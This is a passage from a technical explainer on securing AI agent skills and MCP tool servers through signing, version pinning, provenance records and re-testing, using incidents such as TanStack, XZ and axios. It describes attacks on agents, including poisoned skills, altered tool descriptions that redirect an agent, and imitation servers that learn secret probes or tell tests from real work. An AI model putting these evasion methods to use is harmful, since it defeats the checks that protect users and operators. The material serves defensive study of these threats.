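If any step fails, the program records the reason and doesn't load the skill. There is no option to continue with a warning, and Metere's guidelines forbid any setting that would disable the checks.

Suppose a company allows its accounts team to sign skills labelled up to "internal", and the team signs the invoice skill as "confidential" because invoices contain bank details. The signature is valid, but step 4 rejects the skill. A thief with the team's key would face the same limit, but could choose a lower label to pass step 4. The limit therefore helps against a stolen key only if the program also keeps "internal" skills away from confidential data. Metere's guidelines require labels on tool inputs and outputs, which would make that possible.

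A skill that passes the signature and confidentiality checks is still "unverified" by default, and a person must approve every action that the program can't undo. At the next level, "declared", an authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within its declared capabilities. The invoice skill could then upload PDFs to its text-recognition service without a person approving each upload. "Tested" also requires the skill to pass a trial with agents that try to cause damage. "Formal" requires a machine-checked proof, which Metere describes as an aspiration for now.

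Declared capabilities are more precise than scanners' categories because a network permission names a host and a file permission names a path. The invoice skill would declare one host, the text-recognition service. If somebody added a second address to the manifest, a reviewer could see the change, and if they left it out, the gate should block the connection. Behavioural integrity verification could not distinguish between the two addresses. However, the gate acts only on the agent's tool calls. A script that the agent starts can open its own connections, so the company also needs a network control that covers scripts.

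The seven steps don't compare the declared capabilities with the company's own rules. A company that never allows skills to make payments could add this comparison before step 7 and refuse any skill that declares that capability, instead of waiting for the gate to block a payment.

Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the open-source software the design comes from. The reported experiments test whether the software's activity log matches what agents did and whether its runtime checks block harmful actions. They don't measure how well the import procedure works.

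### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A publisher who signs with the same key for years has to keep it secret throughout. A thief who copies the key can sign harmful skills until every importer has stopped accepting it. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, notes that revoking keys doesn't scale well, and that publishers also have to re-sign everything before a long-term certificate expires.

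Sigstore's *Overview* describes an alternative that ties each signature to an online identity. If the invoice skill's publisher used it, the signing program would create a new key pair, and the publisher would log in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, would check the login and issue a certificate linking the public key to the publisher's account. The certificate lasts roughly ten minutes, according to the security company Evertrust. The program would sign the skill, record the signature in a public log called Rekor, and discard the secret key. An automated build service can also sign under its own identity, with no person logging in.

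The importer checks the signature, confirms that the certificate came from Fulcio, and compares the identity in it with the one expected for this skill. The certificate will usually have expired by then, so the importer also checks that Rekor recorded the signature while the certificate was valid.

This procedure protects against the theft of a stored signing key, because the publisher no longer stores one. The publisher's account now needs protecting instead. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that someone who takes over an account can sign anything that importers trust the account to sign. It recommends two-factor authentication, but Sigstore cannot check whether an account uses it.

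The public log helps people detect misuse that would otherwise stay hidden. Rekor is designed so that its operator can only add entries, and independent monitors compare copies of the log to detect deleted or altered entries. Fulcio's certificates go into a second log. PyPI's *Security model* says people can audit this log to confirm that Fulcio issues certificates only to those who have proved their identity. If a thief signed a false release of the invoice skill at night, the publisher could find the entry the next morning. The log helps only if somebody checks it, and it would not stop anyone from installing the release in the meantime.

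The same signing program supports both approaches. NVIDIA's users check skills against NVIDIA's root certificate, so they have to trust the company to protect its signing keys. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address through Sigstore. IBM therefore has no long-lived key to lose, but its users have to trust Sigstore and the login provider as well as IBM.

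### Old versions and withheld updates

A release keeps its valid signature even after the publisher finds a flaw in it, which makes rollback attacks possible. If version 4 of the invoice skill fixes a leak in version 3, an attacker who controls the download server can offer version 3 again, and all its digests and signatures will match.

Metere requires a program to reject an older version once it has seen a newer one. This protects a laptop that already has version 4, but a new laptop has no record of version 4 and would accept version 3. The rule is also easy to overlook when building the software because it appears in the description of the version field, not among the seven steps.

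An attacker can also keep offering version 3 to someone who already has it. The version number never goes down, so nothing looks wrong, and the user never learns about the fix. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this an indefinite freeze attack. The Update Framework, or TUF, is a design for software updates that protects against both attacks with four kinds of signed file, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes:

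- The root file lists the accepted keys for each of the four kinds of file, and how many of those keys must sign.
- The targets file lists the digests and sizes of the files that users download.
- The snapshot file records which versions of the targets files belong together.
- The timestamp file contains the digest of the current snapshot file and expires soon after signing.

The importer's program downloads the timestamp file first. If an attacker offers last month's copy, that copy has expired, so the program can tell it may be missing an update. The program can't get version 4 while the attacker blocks the connection, but it can warn the user or stop loading the skill. The snapshot file prevents a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker combines genuine files from different dates. This matters for the invoice skill if the publisher releases the skill and its PDF package separately.

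A server has to sign the timestamp file repeatedly, so it needs a key that is always online and easier to steal. TUF therefore limits what that key can do: a thief could use it to hide updates but not to approve new files. More important keys can stay offline, and TUF can require several of them to sign a change, so one stolen key is not enough. Sigstore distributes its own keys through TUF and gives the example of a root with five keys, three of which must sign any change.

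Someone who controls a publisher's key for an hour could exploit version rules by signing a release with an enormous version number, after which importers would reject every genuine release as old. TUF's term for this is a fast-forward attack. Metere's version field appears to have the same weakness, and the procedure includes no steps for a publisher to recover.

### Where the files came from

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) distinguishes integrity claims from provenance claims. An integrity claim ties the files' digest to the identity that vouches for it. A provenance claim also describes the process that produced the files, which helps against an attacker who alters a package between its source code and the finished download.

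SLSA, a framework whose name stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades this evidence. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how somebody built the package | Mistakes |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A build service hardened against interference | Tampering during the build |

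For the invoice skill's PDF package, a level 2 record could show that a particular build service made the package from a particular repository. If someone later replaced the package on the download server, the replacement's digest would not match the record. At level 3, the build service is much harder to subvert.

A SKILL.md file benefits less from these levels because its author writes it by hand and publishes it unchanged. Any harmful sentence would already be in the source, and an accurate build record would show that it came from there. Version 1.2 of SLSA brings back a separate set of levels for source code, which may suit skills better.

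A provenance record could still have helped with postmark-mcp. An accurate record would have listed the developer's repository rather than Postmark's, so an importer who required the official repository would have rejected even the harmless versions.

### Pins that record a name and pins that record bytes

Signatures show who approved a set of files, while a pin keeps the agent on the set that the importer chose. How well it does this depends on what the lockfile records:

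| Entry in the lockfile | What can change without a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Name only | Everything, including the publisher |
| Name and version | The files, if someone can reuse the name or the version label |
| Branch or tag | The files, whenever someone moves the branch or tag |
| Digest or full Git commit identifier | Nothing in the files it covers |

A Git commit identifier works much like a digest, because Git computes it from the saved files and their history. The difference between the second and fourth rows matters most when a marketplace lets people reuse the names of deleted skills. If a stranger published a new "invoice-reader 1.0", the program would reject it only if it had a recorded digest of the original.

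Marketplaces often compute digests when a publisher uploads a skill, so they could supply them to importers with little extra work. specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* describes a draft standard from the internet company Cloudflare for websites that offer skills. Each website publishes an index with an address and a digest for each skill, and the importer's program downloads the skill and checks it against the digest. This detects changes made to a skill on another server, but not changes made by someone who controls the index.

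A digest pin also preserves any harmful content already present when the pin is created. Anyone who pinned the cloned Paperclip skills after 11 July would have locked in the harmful version. Because a pin blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates, a company that uses pins needs someone to review new releases and update the lockfile.

### Pinning and signing tool definitions

The user of a remote MCP server has no files to pin, but can pin the tool definitions. When the user approves a tool, the agent's program can store a digest of the tool's name, description and input format. It can then check each new definition the server sends against that digest.

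Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* describes a more direct method. The company's program copies a server's tool definitions into the developer's own code. The model then reads these copies, which change only when the developer edits them, so a new description on the server can't redirect the agent and a new "delete" tool doesn't appear in its list. The developer can also leave out tools the agent doesn't need, which saves space in the context. The tool definitions in GitHub's MCP server, for example, use about 50,000 tokens.

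The agent still calls the original server, so Vercel advises developers to treat the server's answers as untrusted. The copies can also go out of date. If the operator renames a tool or changes its input format, calls to that tool will fail until somebody updates the copy.

ETDI, the proposal from Bhatt and colleagues, adds the provider's signature. The provider signs the whole definition, including its version and the permissions the tool needs. The agent's program checks the signature and compares the definition with the one the user last approved:

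| Definition received | Response |
|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Reject |
| First time the program has seen this tool | Ask the user |
| Same version and same digest | Accept |
| Same version but a different digest | Log possible tampering and ask the user |
| Newer version | Ask the user |
| Older version | Log a warning, with the rest left to policy |

The signature stops an impostor from offering a tool under a trusted provider's name, if the importer has the provider's genuine public key. The stored digest detects changes the provider itself makes. If the provider of get_weather rewrote the tool's description but kept the version number, the user would have to approve the tool again.

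For the case in the last row, the published outline has the program log the warning and then store the older version as the approved one. A developer who followed the outline literally would leave the agent open to rollback.

Bhatt and colleagues also suggest including a digest of the interface between the tool and the service behind it, so that a change to the interface requires a new version and new approval. This would reveal a new input field, for example, but not new code behind the same interface. ETDI would also prompt for approval frequently, because publishers often change definitions for harmless reasons.

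### Certificates for a set of capabilities

The checks above apply to one component at a time. An agent with a valid invoice skill could install a valid web-browsing skill and gain a way to send invoices anywhere, even though every signature still matches. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calls this silent capability escalation and proposes a certificate that covers the agent's whole set of skills and tools.

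Each entry in the set has an identifier, a version, a digest and permissions. The issuer writes the entries in canonical form and computes one digest, H, of the whole list. When the agent later tries to use a protected account or service, the verifier computes H again from the skills the agent has at that moment. Access requires

H(current skills) = H(certified skills)

Suppose a company certifies its accounts agent with the invoice skill and a calendar skill. If the agent then installs a browser skill, the two values differ, and the agent loses access to the accounting system until a person issues a new certificate. H doesn't include conversation history or stored preferences, so ordinary use doesn't change it.

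Zhou measured the basic version of the check at 97 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. In tests with five to twenty agents, the full framework detected all seven staged attacks in real time with no false alarms. Zhou designed both the framework and the attacks, so the detection result is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

The operator of a closed-source tool can change its code without changing H, because the digest covers only the tool's public description (name, version and input format). The verifier also needs a reliable list of the agent's current skills, because a compromised agent that supplied its own list could leave out the new skill. A company with many automatic updates would have to issue certificates constantly.

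*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) would also tie each skill's credential to one agent. An attacker could not then copy the credential to another agent, and the skill's permissions could not exceed that agent's limit. The paper presents only a design and reports no measurements.

### Adoption in late 2026

Few of these mechanisms protect ordinary users of skills and MCP servers. The Agent Skills format has no field for a digest or signature. A September 2026 copy of the specification, in Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (SKILL.md format, verbatim)*, lists six header fields: name, description, licence, compatibility, metadata and allowed tools. A publisher could put a digest under metadata, but the format doesn't require any program to check it.

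Li, Huang and colleagues reported in October 2026 that agents install skills without signatures or permission manifests. Their study concentrates on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Most of its conclusions rest on documentation and design analysis rather than experiments, so a vendor may have a check that it hasn't documented.

The marketplaces differ mainly in what they could offer an importer:

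- **ClawHub** could sign the digests it already computes for its malware scans, but Snyk found no code signing there in February, and the later changes concern scanning and publishing rules.
- **skills.sh** has no copy of its own to sign. A publisher can put an OMS signature file in the GitHub repository, where it will travel with the skill, but the user still has to run the verifier.
- **The MCP registry** has no record of tool definitions, so a program can't use it to find out whether a server's definitions have changed since the user approved them.

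NVIDIA's catalogue is the clearest exception, because it provides a signature for each verified skill and instructions for checking it. But it covers only NVIDIA's own skills, and users have to remember to run the check as a separate command. Package registries have made more progress. PyPI supports Sigstore-based attestations, so the invoice skill's PDF package might come with better evidence of its origin than the SKILL.md file that tells the agent how to use it.

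A company that accepted only skills signed by their publishers would therefore have to reject almost everything on the public marketplaces. It can instead review the skills it needs, sign its own copies and let its agents load only those. Metere assumes this kind of arrangement, with the operator controlling the trust root, and OMS works with a company's private keys. Public marketplaces would not have to change anything, but every update would have to wait for the company's review.

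## What a valid signature does not show

A company that loads only signed skills still has to decide what to conclude when a signature is valid. It is easy to run together four claims about a component:

- Nobody has changed the bytes since the signing.
- A particular party approved them.
- A particular process built them.
- They behave as the published specification describes.

A digest in a signed statement is evidence that the bytes are unchanged. The signature also links them to the party that approved them, if nobody else can use that party's key or account. A provenance attestation can be evidence of how they were built, if the build service kept an accurate record. None of this is evidence about behaviour, because a signing program signs harmful and harmless scripts alike.

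A bare signature doesn't show which claim the signer is making. SLSA notes that it could mean that the signer produced the files or that the signer considers them fit for some purpose, so the signer and the importer have to agree on the meaning beforehand. An attestation removes this ambiguity by putting the claim in writing. For example, a testing company could sign the statement "this skill passed our tests". An importer could then confirm who made the statement, but how far they could rely on it would still depend on the tests.

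Organisations that offer signing generally acknowledge this limit. NVIDIA tells users of its signed skills that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." npm's *Generating provenance statements* explains that provenance links a package to source code and build instructions that developers can audit, but warns that the package may still contain malicious code. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature on an MCP tool covers a hidden routine along with the rest of the code.

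### The attack on TanStack

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 harmful versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, two of each, within six minutes. All 84 came through the project's own release pipeline with valid provenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* describes the attack as part of the largest wave of Mini Shai-Hulud, a malware campaign that began in April with packages related to the software company SAP.

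The attacker did not steal an npm password or access key. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which GitHub's automation service gives the release job a short-lived token that identifies the project and the job. npm accepts this token in place of a password, and the job can also use it to obtain a Sigstore certificate and sign the provenance.

TanStack's *Postmortem* identifies three weaknesses, each necessary for the attack and none sufficient alone:

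1. A job that measured the size of packages ran code from strangers' proposed changes with access to some of the project's own resources.
2. That job shared a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later builds, with the release job.
3. Code running inside the release job could reach the job's identity token.

That morning, the attacker proposed a change whose code left altered files in the cache, then emptied the proposal and closed it. Nearly eight hours later, the maintainers accepted two unrelated changes, each of which started the release job. The job loaded the altered files, failed its tests, and skipped its publishing step. But the attacker's code was running inside the job, and it took the token and published to npm directly.

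Installing an affected version ran a program that collected the victim's credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. SLSA reports that the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and from UiPath, which also offers agent templates. The monitoring company Grafana Labs confirmed a breach of its GitHub environment but found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems (*Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, 2026).

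An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first release. TanStack had no alert of its own. It could not withdraw most of the harmful versions, because npm does not let publishers remove a package that other packages depend on. People could still install them while TanStack waited for npm's security team.

### SLSA's reply

The attestations on the harmful packages correctly named the repository, the release job and the build service. SLSA calls them indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. An importer who checked all three details would have accepted the packages.

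However, nobody at TanStack had approved these releases. They were published under a project identity that belonged to an automated job, although importers tend to assume that maintainers intended any release under their project's identity. TanStack acknowledges that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases, so any code that runs in the job can obtain a token and publish.

The security company StepSecurity said the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations, the highest grade in SLSA's scheme for builds. SLSA disagrees. It accepts that the signatures were valid but replies that the build platform did not meet the isolation requirements of Level 3, which include these rules:

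- One build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build must not be able to influence the environment of a later build.

The attack broke all three. According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require a platform to isolate builds from one another.

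This answer is consistent with the published standard, but importers will find it hard to apply because a valid signature doesn't establish a platform's level. Somebody has to assess the platform separately, and the importer has to know the result. A company that had insisted on Level 3 would have rejected the harmful TanStack packages, along with every genuine TanStack release from the same pipeline.

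### What a Level 3 platform would have stopped

| Part of the attack | Effect of a Level 3 platform |
|---|---|
| A stranger's code ran in one of TanStack's jobs | None, since SLSA does not cover how a project configures its triggers |
| The code left altered files for the release job | Prevented |
| Code in the release job used the project's signing identity | Prevented |
| The malware published other packages with victims' credentials | Limited, if importers demanded Level 3 provenance for those packages |

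SLSA's claim that a conforming platform would have prevented this attack holds up, because the attacker needed every step. A different attack using the same faulty trigger might still have worked. SLSA notes that the trigger can also expose publishing credentials. Someone who stole those credentials could publish a package without Level 3 provenance, and only importers who required that provenance would be safe.

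According to the standard, Level 3 is also "limited to ensuring that a well-intentioned build runs securely". If a maintainer accepted a harmful change, a conforming platform would build it as written. On GitHub, projects can reach Level 3 by using a shared release job instead of writing their own, but they then have to trust whoever controls that job.

SLSA also recommends an alert whenever a failed job publishes something, as both of TanStack's failed jobs did. It estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, since the researcher raised the alarm within half an hour and much of the later delay came from removing the packages. TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke the tests. A more careful attacker would have let the job succeed, and the alert would not have fired.

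An attacker would find it harder to evade an independent rebuild, in which another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines and compares the results. The altered cache would not have affected the second build, so the two packages would have differed. The comparison works only if untampered builds of the same source produce identical files, which many projects have not achieved.

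GitHub, which also runs npm, has since addressed several of these weaknesses. In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, which holds a new release until a person approves it with a second login factor. This adds the human approval that TanStack's releases lacked, but projects have to opt in. In June, GitHub restricted the ability of less trusted jobs to change the shared cache and made its standard download step block strangers' code in the most commonly exploited situations.

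### The XZ backdoor

In the XZ case, the approval was genuine, but it came from the attacker. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems. A developer using the name Jia Tan became a co-maintainer in 2022, after what *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes as a long campaign to pressure the existing maintainer into handing over access. In early 2024, Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a hidden backdoor.

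The other maintainer, Lasse Collin, who writes as Larhzu (2024), confirmed that Tan had created and signed both release archives. Checking the signatures would have correctly shown that the files were unchanged and that an authorised maintainer had approved them.

Checking how the release archives were built might have helped. According to the message that disclosed the backdoor on the oss-sec mailing list, one part of it was only in the release archives, not in the public source code. If users had accepted only archives that a known service had built from the public repository, Tan would have had to put that part in the repository, where other developers could have seen it.

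Tan might still have succeeded, because a maintainer can disguise harmful code as an ordinary change. SLSA lists a producer who deliberately harms users as a threat, but states that its controls cannot directly prevent this. The controls also do not address a reviewer who approves a change without reading it or fails to recognise the harm.

### The invoice skill

The importer could see a valid signature on the invoice skill's SKILL.md, script and lockfile, and the strict check could pass, even if the script attaches a customer list to every upload. The publisher may have turned malicious, as in the XZ case, or an attacker may have taken over the publisher's release job without the publisher's knowledge, as in the TanStack case.

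The description can also become false without an attack. If the publisher switches to another text-recognition service, as in the earlier example, and signs the new version without correcting the description, the signature will still be valid.

The skill's behaviour also depends on things outside the signed folder:

| Outside the signed files | What could change | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The text-recognition service | The operator could keep copies of invoices or return altered text | Limit what the skill sends, because the user cannot fix the service's code |
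| A linked setup page | Its owner could replace the instructions, as AIR did | Copy the page into the folder before signing |
| A PDF package without a pin | The registry could supply a harmful release | Record the package's digest in the signed lockfile |
| The model | A new version could interpret the same instructions differently | Fix the model version where the provider allows it, and re-test after a change |

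If the publisher copies the page and pins the package, the signature covers more of the skill, but the publisher still has to review what it copies and pins. Aun and colleagues note that a signature also covers a dependency that the publisher has updated to a compromised version. SLSA treats each package that a program loads when it runs as separate from the program, so the invoice skill's own build record would not cover the PDF package.

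A valid signature does not cover the remote service or the model that an agent uses. The signed files can name both, but an operator can change the service or the model while keeping the same address or name.

### Attacks that signing would have stopped

Most attackers in the earlier cases didn't have to defeat a signature, because nobody was checking one. A rule to accept only servers signed by Postmark would have kept out postmark-mcp, as would the provenance check described earlier. In the MCPoison attack on Cursor, a digest of the approved entry would have revealed the replaced command, even without a signature.

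If the genuine Paperclip project had signed its skills, the attacker who cloned them could have copied the signatures along with the files, and the clones would have passed verification while they were still harmless. Once the attacker added the harmful setup documents, a strict check would have failed, but a lenient one might not have.

Signatures would also have protected users of the skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found exposed to repository takeover, because a stranger who registers an abandoned GitHub name doesn't get the old publisher's secret key. A certificate tied only to the account name might give less protection, since the stranger would own that name.

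ClawHavoc would probably have continued much as before if ClawHub had accepted signatures from anyone, because the attackers could have signed their own skills. Only a short list of accepted signers would have kept them out. AIR's attack would have passed even a strict check, because the signed skill never changed.

In March 2026, npm accepted a malicious release of axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests, despite evidence that the release was not legitimate. The attacker had hijacked the main maintainer's npm account and published version 1.14.1. Endor Labs found that every legitimate 1.x release had come through GitHub's trusted publishing, but the attacker published this one by hand with a stolen access token. The release also had no matching change in the project's repository. Datadog Security Labs estimates that for about three hours, anyone who installed axios without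 a pinned version received the harmful release.

According to VentureBeat (2026), npm had no rule to reject a release without provenance from a project that normally supplied it. pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, offers a "no-downgrade" policy that blocks a package when the evidence behind it becomes weaker. Ledger explains that pnpm applies this policy before installation, while npm's signature check is a separate command that users run afterwards. Malware often runs during installation, so a later check may be too late. pnpm's policy should have stopped the axios release, but the TanStack packages came with the usual provenance and would probably have passed.

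Such a policy also needs attestations on earlier releases to compare with. PyPI (2026) describes how attackers used an exposed access token to publish harmful releases of LiteLLM, a library that AI applications use to call language models. If a project's earlier releases have no attestations, a missing attestation on a harmful release is not a warning sign.

### Evidence after an attack

Even when signatures and build records fail to prevent an attack, they narrow down what investigators have to search. In December 2024, attackers published four harmful versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attestations and Sigstore's public log showed that the first of these had come through the project's own release job. The harmful code therefore had to be in the source or enter during the build, and investigators traced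 it to a poisoned cache. The TanStack attacker exploited the same kind of weakness 17 months later.

The later Ultralytics releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a different route, an old access token that nobody had revoked. Without the build records, investigators might have fixed the cache and taken longer to notice the attacker's second way in.

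In the XZ case, signatures helped show who made which release. Collin could state that Tan had signed the archives Tan created, and that Collin himself had created every archive with Collin's signature. The signatures did not reveal who Tan was. The XZ Utils list of authors refers to "the team behind him" and records that he disappeared when the backdoor came to light. A signature can link several releases to one key or account even when nobody knows who controls it.

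That connection also affects how precisely importers can withdraw trust. After the XZ backdoor, a software distributor could reject every archive that Tan had signed and keep those from Collin. With TanStack, the harmful and genuine releases had the same identity, so blocking it would have blocked both. Importers instead needed a list of the 84 affected versions.

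## Re-testing a component against recorded answers

A signature can't cover the code behind a remote tool, but anyone who can call the tool can test it. In active re-testing, a company records a tool's answers to a set of test inputs while it still trusts the tool. Later, it resends some of those inputs and compares the new answers with the old ones. This can reveal new code behind an unchanged description, which a digest of the tool definition would miss. Unlike when it watches real sessions, the company chooses the inputs and already knows what the answers should be.

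*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for MCP tools. An agent can use it to pick the genuine tool from several with the same description, or to check whether somebody has replaced a single server that has a trusted name.

### From test inputs to a distance

Suppose the invoice skill's text-recognition service runs as an MCP server. Its only tool takes an invoice and returns the supplier, date, amount due, currency and number of pages.

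ProbeID first builds a set of test inputs, called probes, from the tool's input format. The probes include extreme values for numbers, each option in a fixed list, and requests with and without the optional fields. This suits a unit converter, but an input format that only asks for a PDF provides little information for building probes, so here the company would have to supply sample invoices. ProbeID then sends every probe to the trusted tool and stores the answers.

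Many answers contain details that change on every call, such as a timestamp or request number. Before comparing answers, ProbeID removes twelve such fields by name, puts the remaining fields in a fixed order and rounds decimals to six places. One of the twelve is "date". If the invoice tool used that field name and its operator falsified the date on every invoice, ProbeID would not detect the change. A company should therefore check the list against each tool.

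When the agent needs the tool, ProbeID draws a secret random sample of m probes and sends them to each candidate. It scores the disagreement between each answer and the recorded one from 0 (the same) to 1 (entirely different). For an answer with several fields, the score is the average over the fields. The invoice tool has four fields left once the date is gone, so a wrong amount scores 0.25. Error codes and any observed changes to stored data also count. A candidate's distance is its mean disagreement over the probes:

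distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

Here d₁ is the disagreement on the first probe, and so on. If the operator falsified the amount due on 40% of invoices, the expected distance would be 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

ProbeID picks the candidate with the smallest distance, but it abstains if that distance is above a threshold or if the runner-up is almost as close. After an abstention, a person can investigate, or the agent can go back to choosing by description without the protection of the test.

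### How many probes are enough

A small sample may happen to miss the inputs on which an imitation misbehaves. Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest candidate is the right one with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) × ln(2(n + k)/δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of probes sent to each candidate.
- γ is the margin. Every wrong candidate's expected distance exceeds the genuine tool's by at least this much.
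- n is the number of tools in the registry and k the number of imitations added to it, so there are at most n + k candidates.
- δ is the accepted chance of error.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

With γ = 0.3, ten candidates and δ = 0.05, 2/γ² is about 22.2 and ln(400) is about 5.99. Their product is about 133.1, so the company needs 134 probes per candidate, or 1,340 calls in all. Doubling the number of candidates raises the requirement only to 149 probes per candidate, but halving the margin γ raises it to 533. An attacker therefore gains much more from making one imitation subtle than from publishing many.

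The proof assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates, that ProbeID draws the probes at random and always picks a candidate, and that one answer doesn't affect the next. If ProbeID may abstain, the chance of a wrong choice is still at most δ, but guaranteeing an answer in this example takes 533 probes.

With a single server, there is no runner-up to compare. ProbeID accepts the server if its distance is no greater than

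s + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

The self-distance, s, measures how much the genuine tool's answers varied between two recordings, and is 0 for a tool that always answers the same way. The square-root term allows for sampling error. With s = 0 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.060 for 512 probes and 0.51 for seven.

ProbeID is guaranteed to refuse a replacement with 95% probability only if the replacement's expected distance exceeds s by more than twice the square-root term. That margin is 0.12 for 512 probes and 1.03 for seven, which no replacement can reach because distances stop at 1. Detecting the falsified amounts, at a distance of 0.10, with the same guarantee would need 738 probes.

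A cruder comparison that counts any difference as 1 works better here. It gives the falsified amounts a distance of 0.40, and 47 probes are enough.

### Picking the genuine tool

Chen and colleagues tested identification using recorded answers from a large collection of public online services. They paired each genuine tool with up to eight imitations that had the same description but either changed values or left out a field. With eight imitations and at most 12 probes, ProbeID picked the genuine tool in 95.6% of 450 cases. Methods that chose by description were right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing.

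Plain equality did as well as ProbeID. In a larger set of similar cases with four imitations, both scored 95.2%, and a method that compared only the type and length of the answers scored 92.7%. The experiment is good evidence for checking answers when descriptions are identical, but it gives no reason to prefer ProbeID's distance to plain equality.

The 95.6% also comes from forcing ProbeID to choose every time. When the researchers later applied thresholds based on their theory, ProbeID decided only 69 of the 450 cases, all correctly, and abstained on the rest. Twelve probes are too few to satisfy the formula in most cases.

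ProbeID's graded distance is more useful than plain equality when answers contain harmless variation. The researchers added ten constantly changing fields to each answer, with names that were not on ProbeID's list. Plain equality then treated every answer as different and its score fell to 8.3%, while the graded distance still scored 95.0%.

### Protecting a working agent

In another experiment, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B carried out 16 tasks using four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced the servers with altered versions. Afterwards, they repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find out which answers had been wrong.

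| Result with altered servers | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the calls they could check | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks with at least one wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

ProbeID made 269 checks with the genuine servers and refused nothing. The benchmark's scoring counted every task as a success in all the runs, including those with wrong answers. A company that monitored only task success would therefore have missed the tampering.

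All 20 remaining wrong answers came from two tools that passed every check. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent stored earlier under a name. The probes used names that nobody had stored, so the genuine and altered versions gave the same response, that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converts units in batches. The generator could produce only seven different probes for it, and none triggered the altered conversions. Both tools had a distance of exactly 0, so sending the same probes more often would not have helped.

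ProbeID sent about 500 probes per check and 126,428 in the whole run with altered servers. Plain equality with at most 32 probes per check let through 22 wrong answers and left eight tasks affected, but it needed only 8,412 probes. The researchers chose that setting after seeing earlier results, so the reduction in probes needs confirmation on new tools.

They also studied 38 read-only tools, fixing the rules before they drew any probes. Of these, 22 ran locally and had enough distinct inputs for a proper test. When a replacement altered every answer, ProbeID refused all 22. When a replacement altered the answers to only one input in twenty, it accepted 14 of the 22. A stricter threshold, added later, stopped those too, but it also refused every legitimate update that changed an answer. A company would have to decide how many genuine updates it is willing to review to catch rare alterations.

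### Eleven weeks of real servers

Chen and colleagues also measured how often ordinary tools change their answers. They installed 16 published MCP servers at fixed versions, recorded answers from 59 read-only tools and repeated the probes eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers by more than their normal variation, although every server's version number stayed the same.

| Tools | What changed | Cause |
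|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
| Three tools on two other servers | The wording of error messages | A reinstallation brought in a different version of a shared library |
| A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation | Distance rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55 | Unknown, but probably the online service behind it |

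The count leaves out three tools whose changes came from the test equipment. The researchers found no evidence of malice in the other seven.

A lockfile that covered every dependency would probably have prevented the changed error messages, but not the other four changes, because those answers came from services on other people's machines. At the same rate, a company with 100 such tools would have to investigate about 12 every eleven weeks, even with no attacks. The rate may differ for other servers, since the researchers chose reputable ones that needed no login.

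The changes were also easier to find by reading the records than by applying an automatic rule. Plain equality with at most 32 probes, applied to the final set of answers, refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded probe, which made the threshold too high for any answer to exceed.

### What recorded answers miss

Re-testing would probably not have caught postmark-mcp, because the harmful version's answers would have matched the recorded ones. It would also miss a text-recognition service that secretly kept copies of invoices. ProbeID can compare side effects only if the tester can observe them.

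An attacker can also change a tool's behaviour on only a few inputs. Suppose the invoice tool changes the bank details for one supplier, which accounts for 1% of the recorded invoices. If the tool behaves correctly on a share ρ of inputs, the chance that m random probes all miss the change is about ρᵐ. With ρ = 0.99, a hundred probes miss it 37% of the time, and the company needs 299 for a 95% chance of detecting it. These figures assume that the company treats a single mismatch as a failure, which is practical only if the tool always gives the same answer to the same input. The probes can't detect the change at all if the recorded invoices include none from that supplier.

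The sample of probes has to stay secret because an operator who knows them can answer them correctly and alter every other answer. In the researchers' tests, an imitation that knew a fixed set of probes was never identified, however many probes they sent. But a remote operator sees each probe and can save it for later checks. The agent experiment used the whole bank at each check, so a patient attacker could have learned every probe. Keeping some probes in reserve delays this. None of the altered servers in that experiment was set up to distinguish tests from real work, which might be easy if the sample invoices look artificial.

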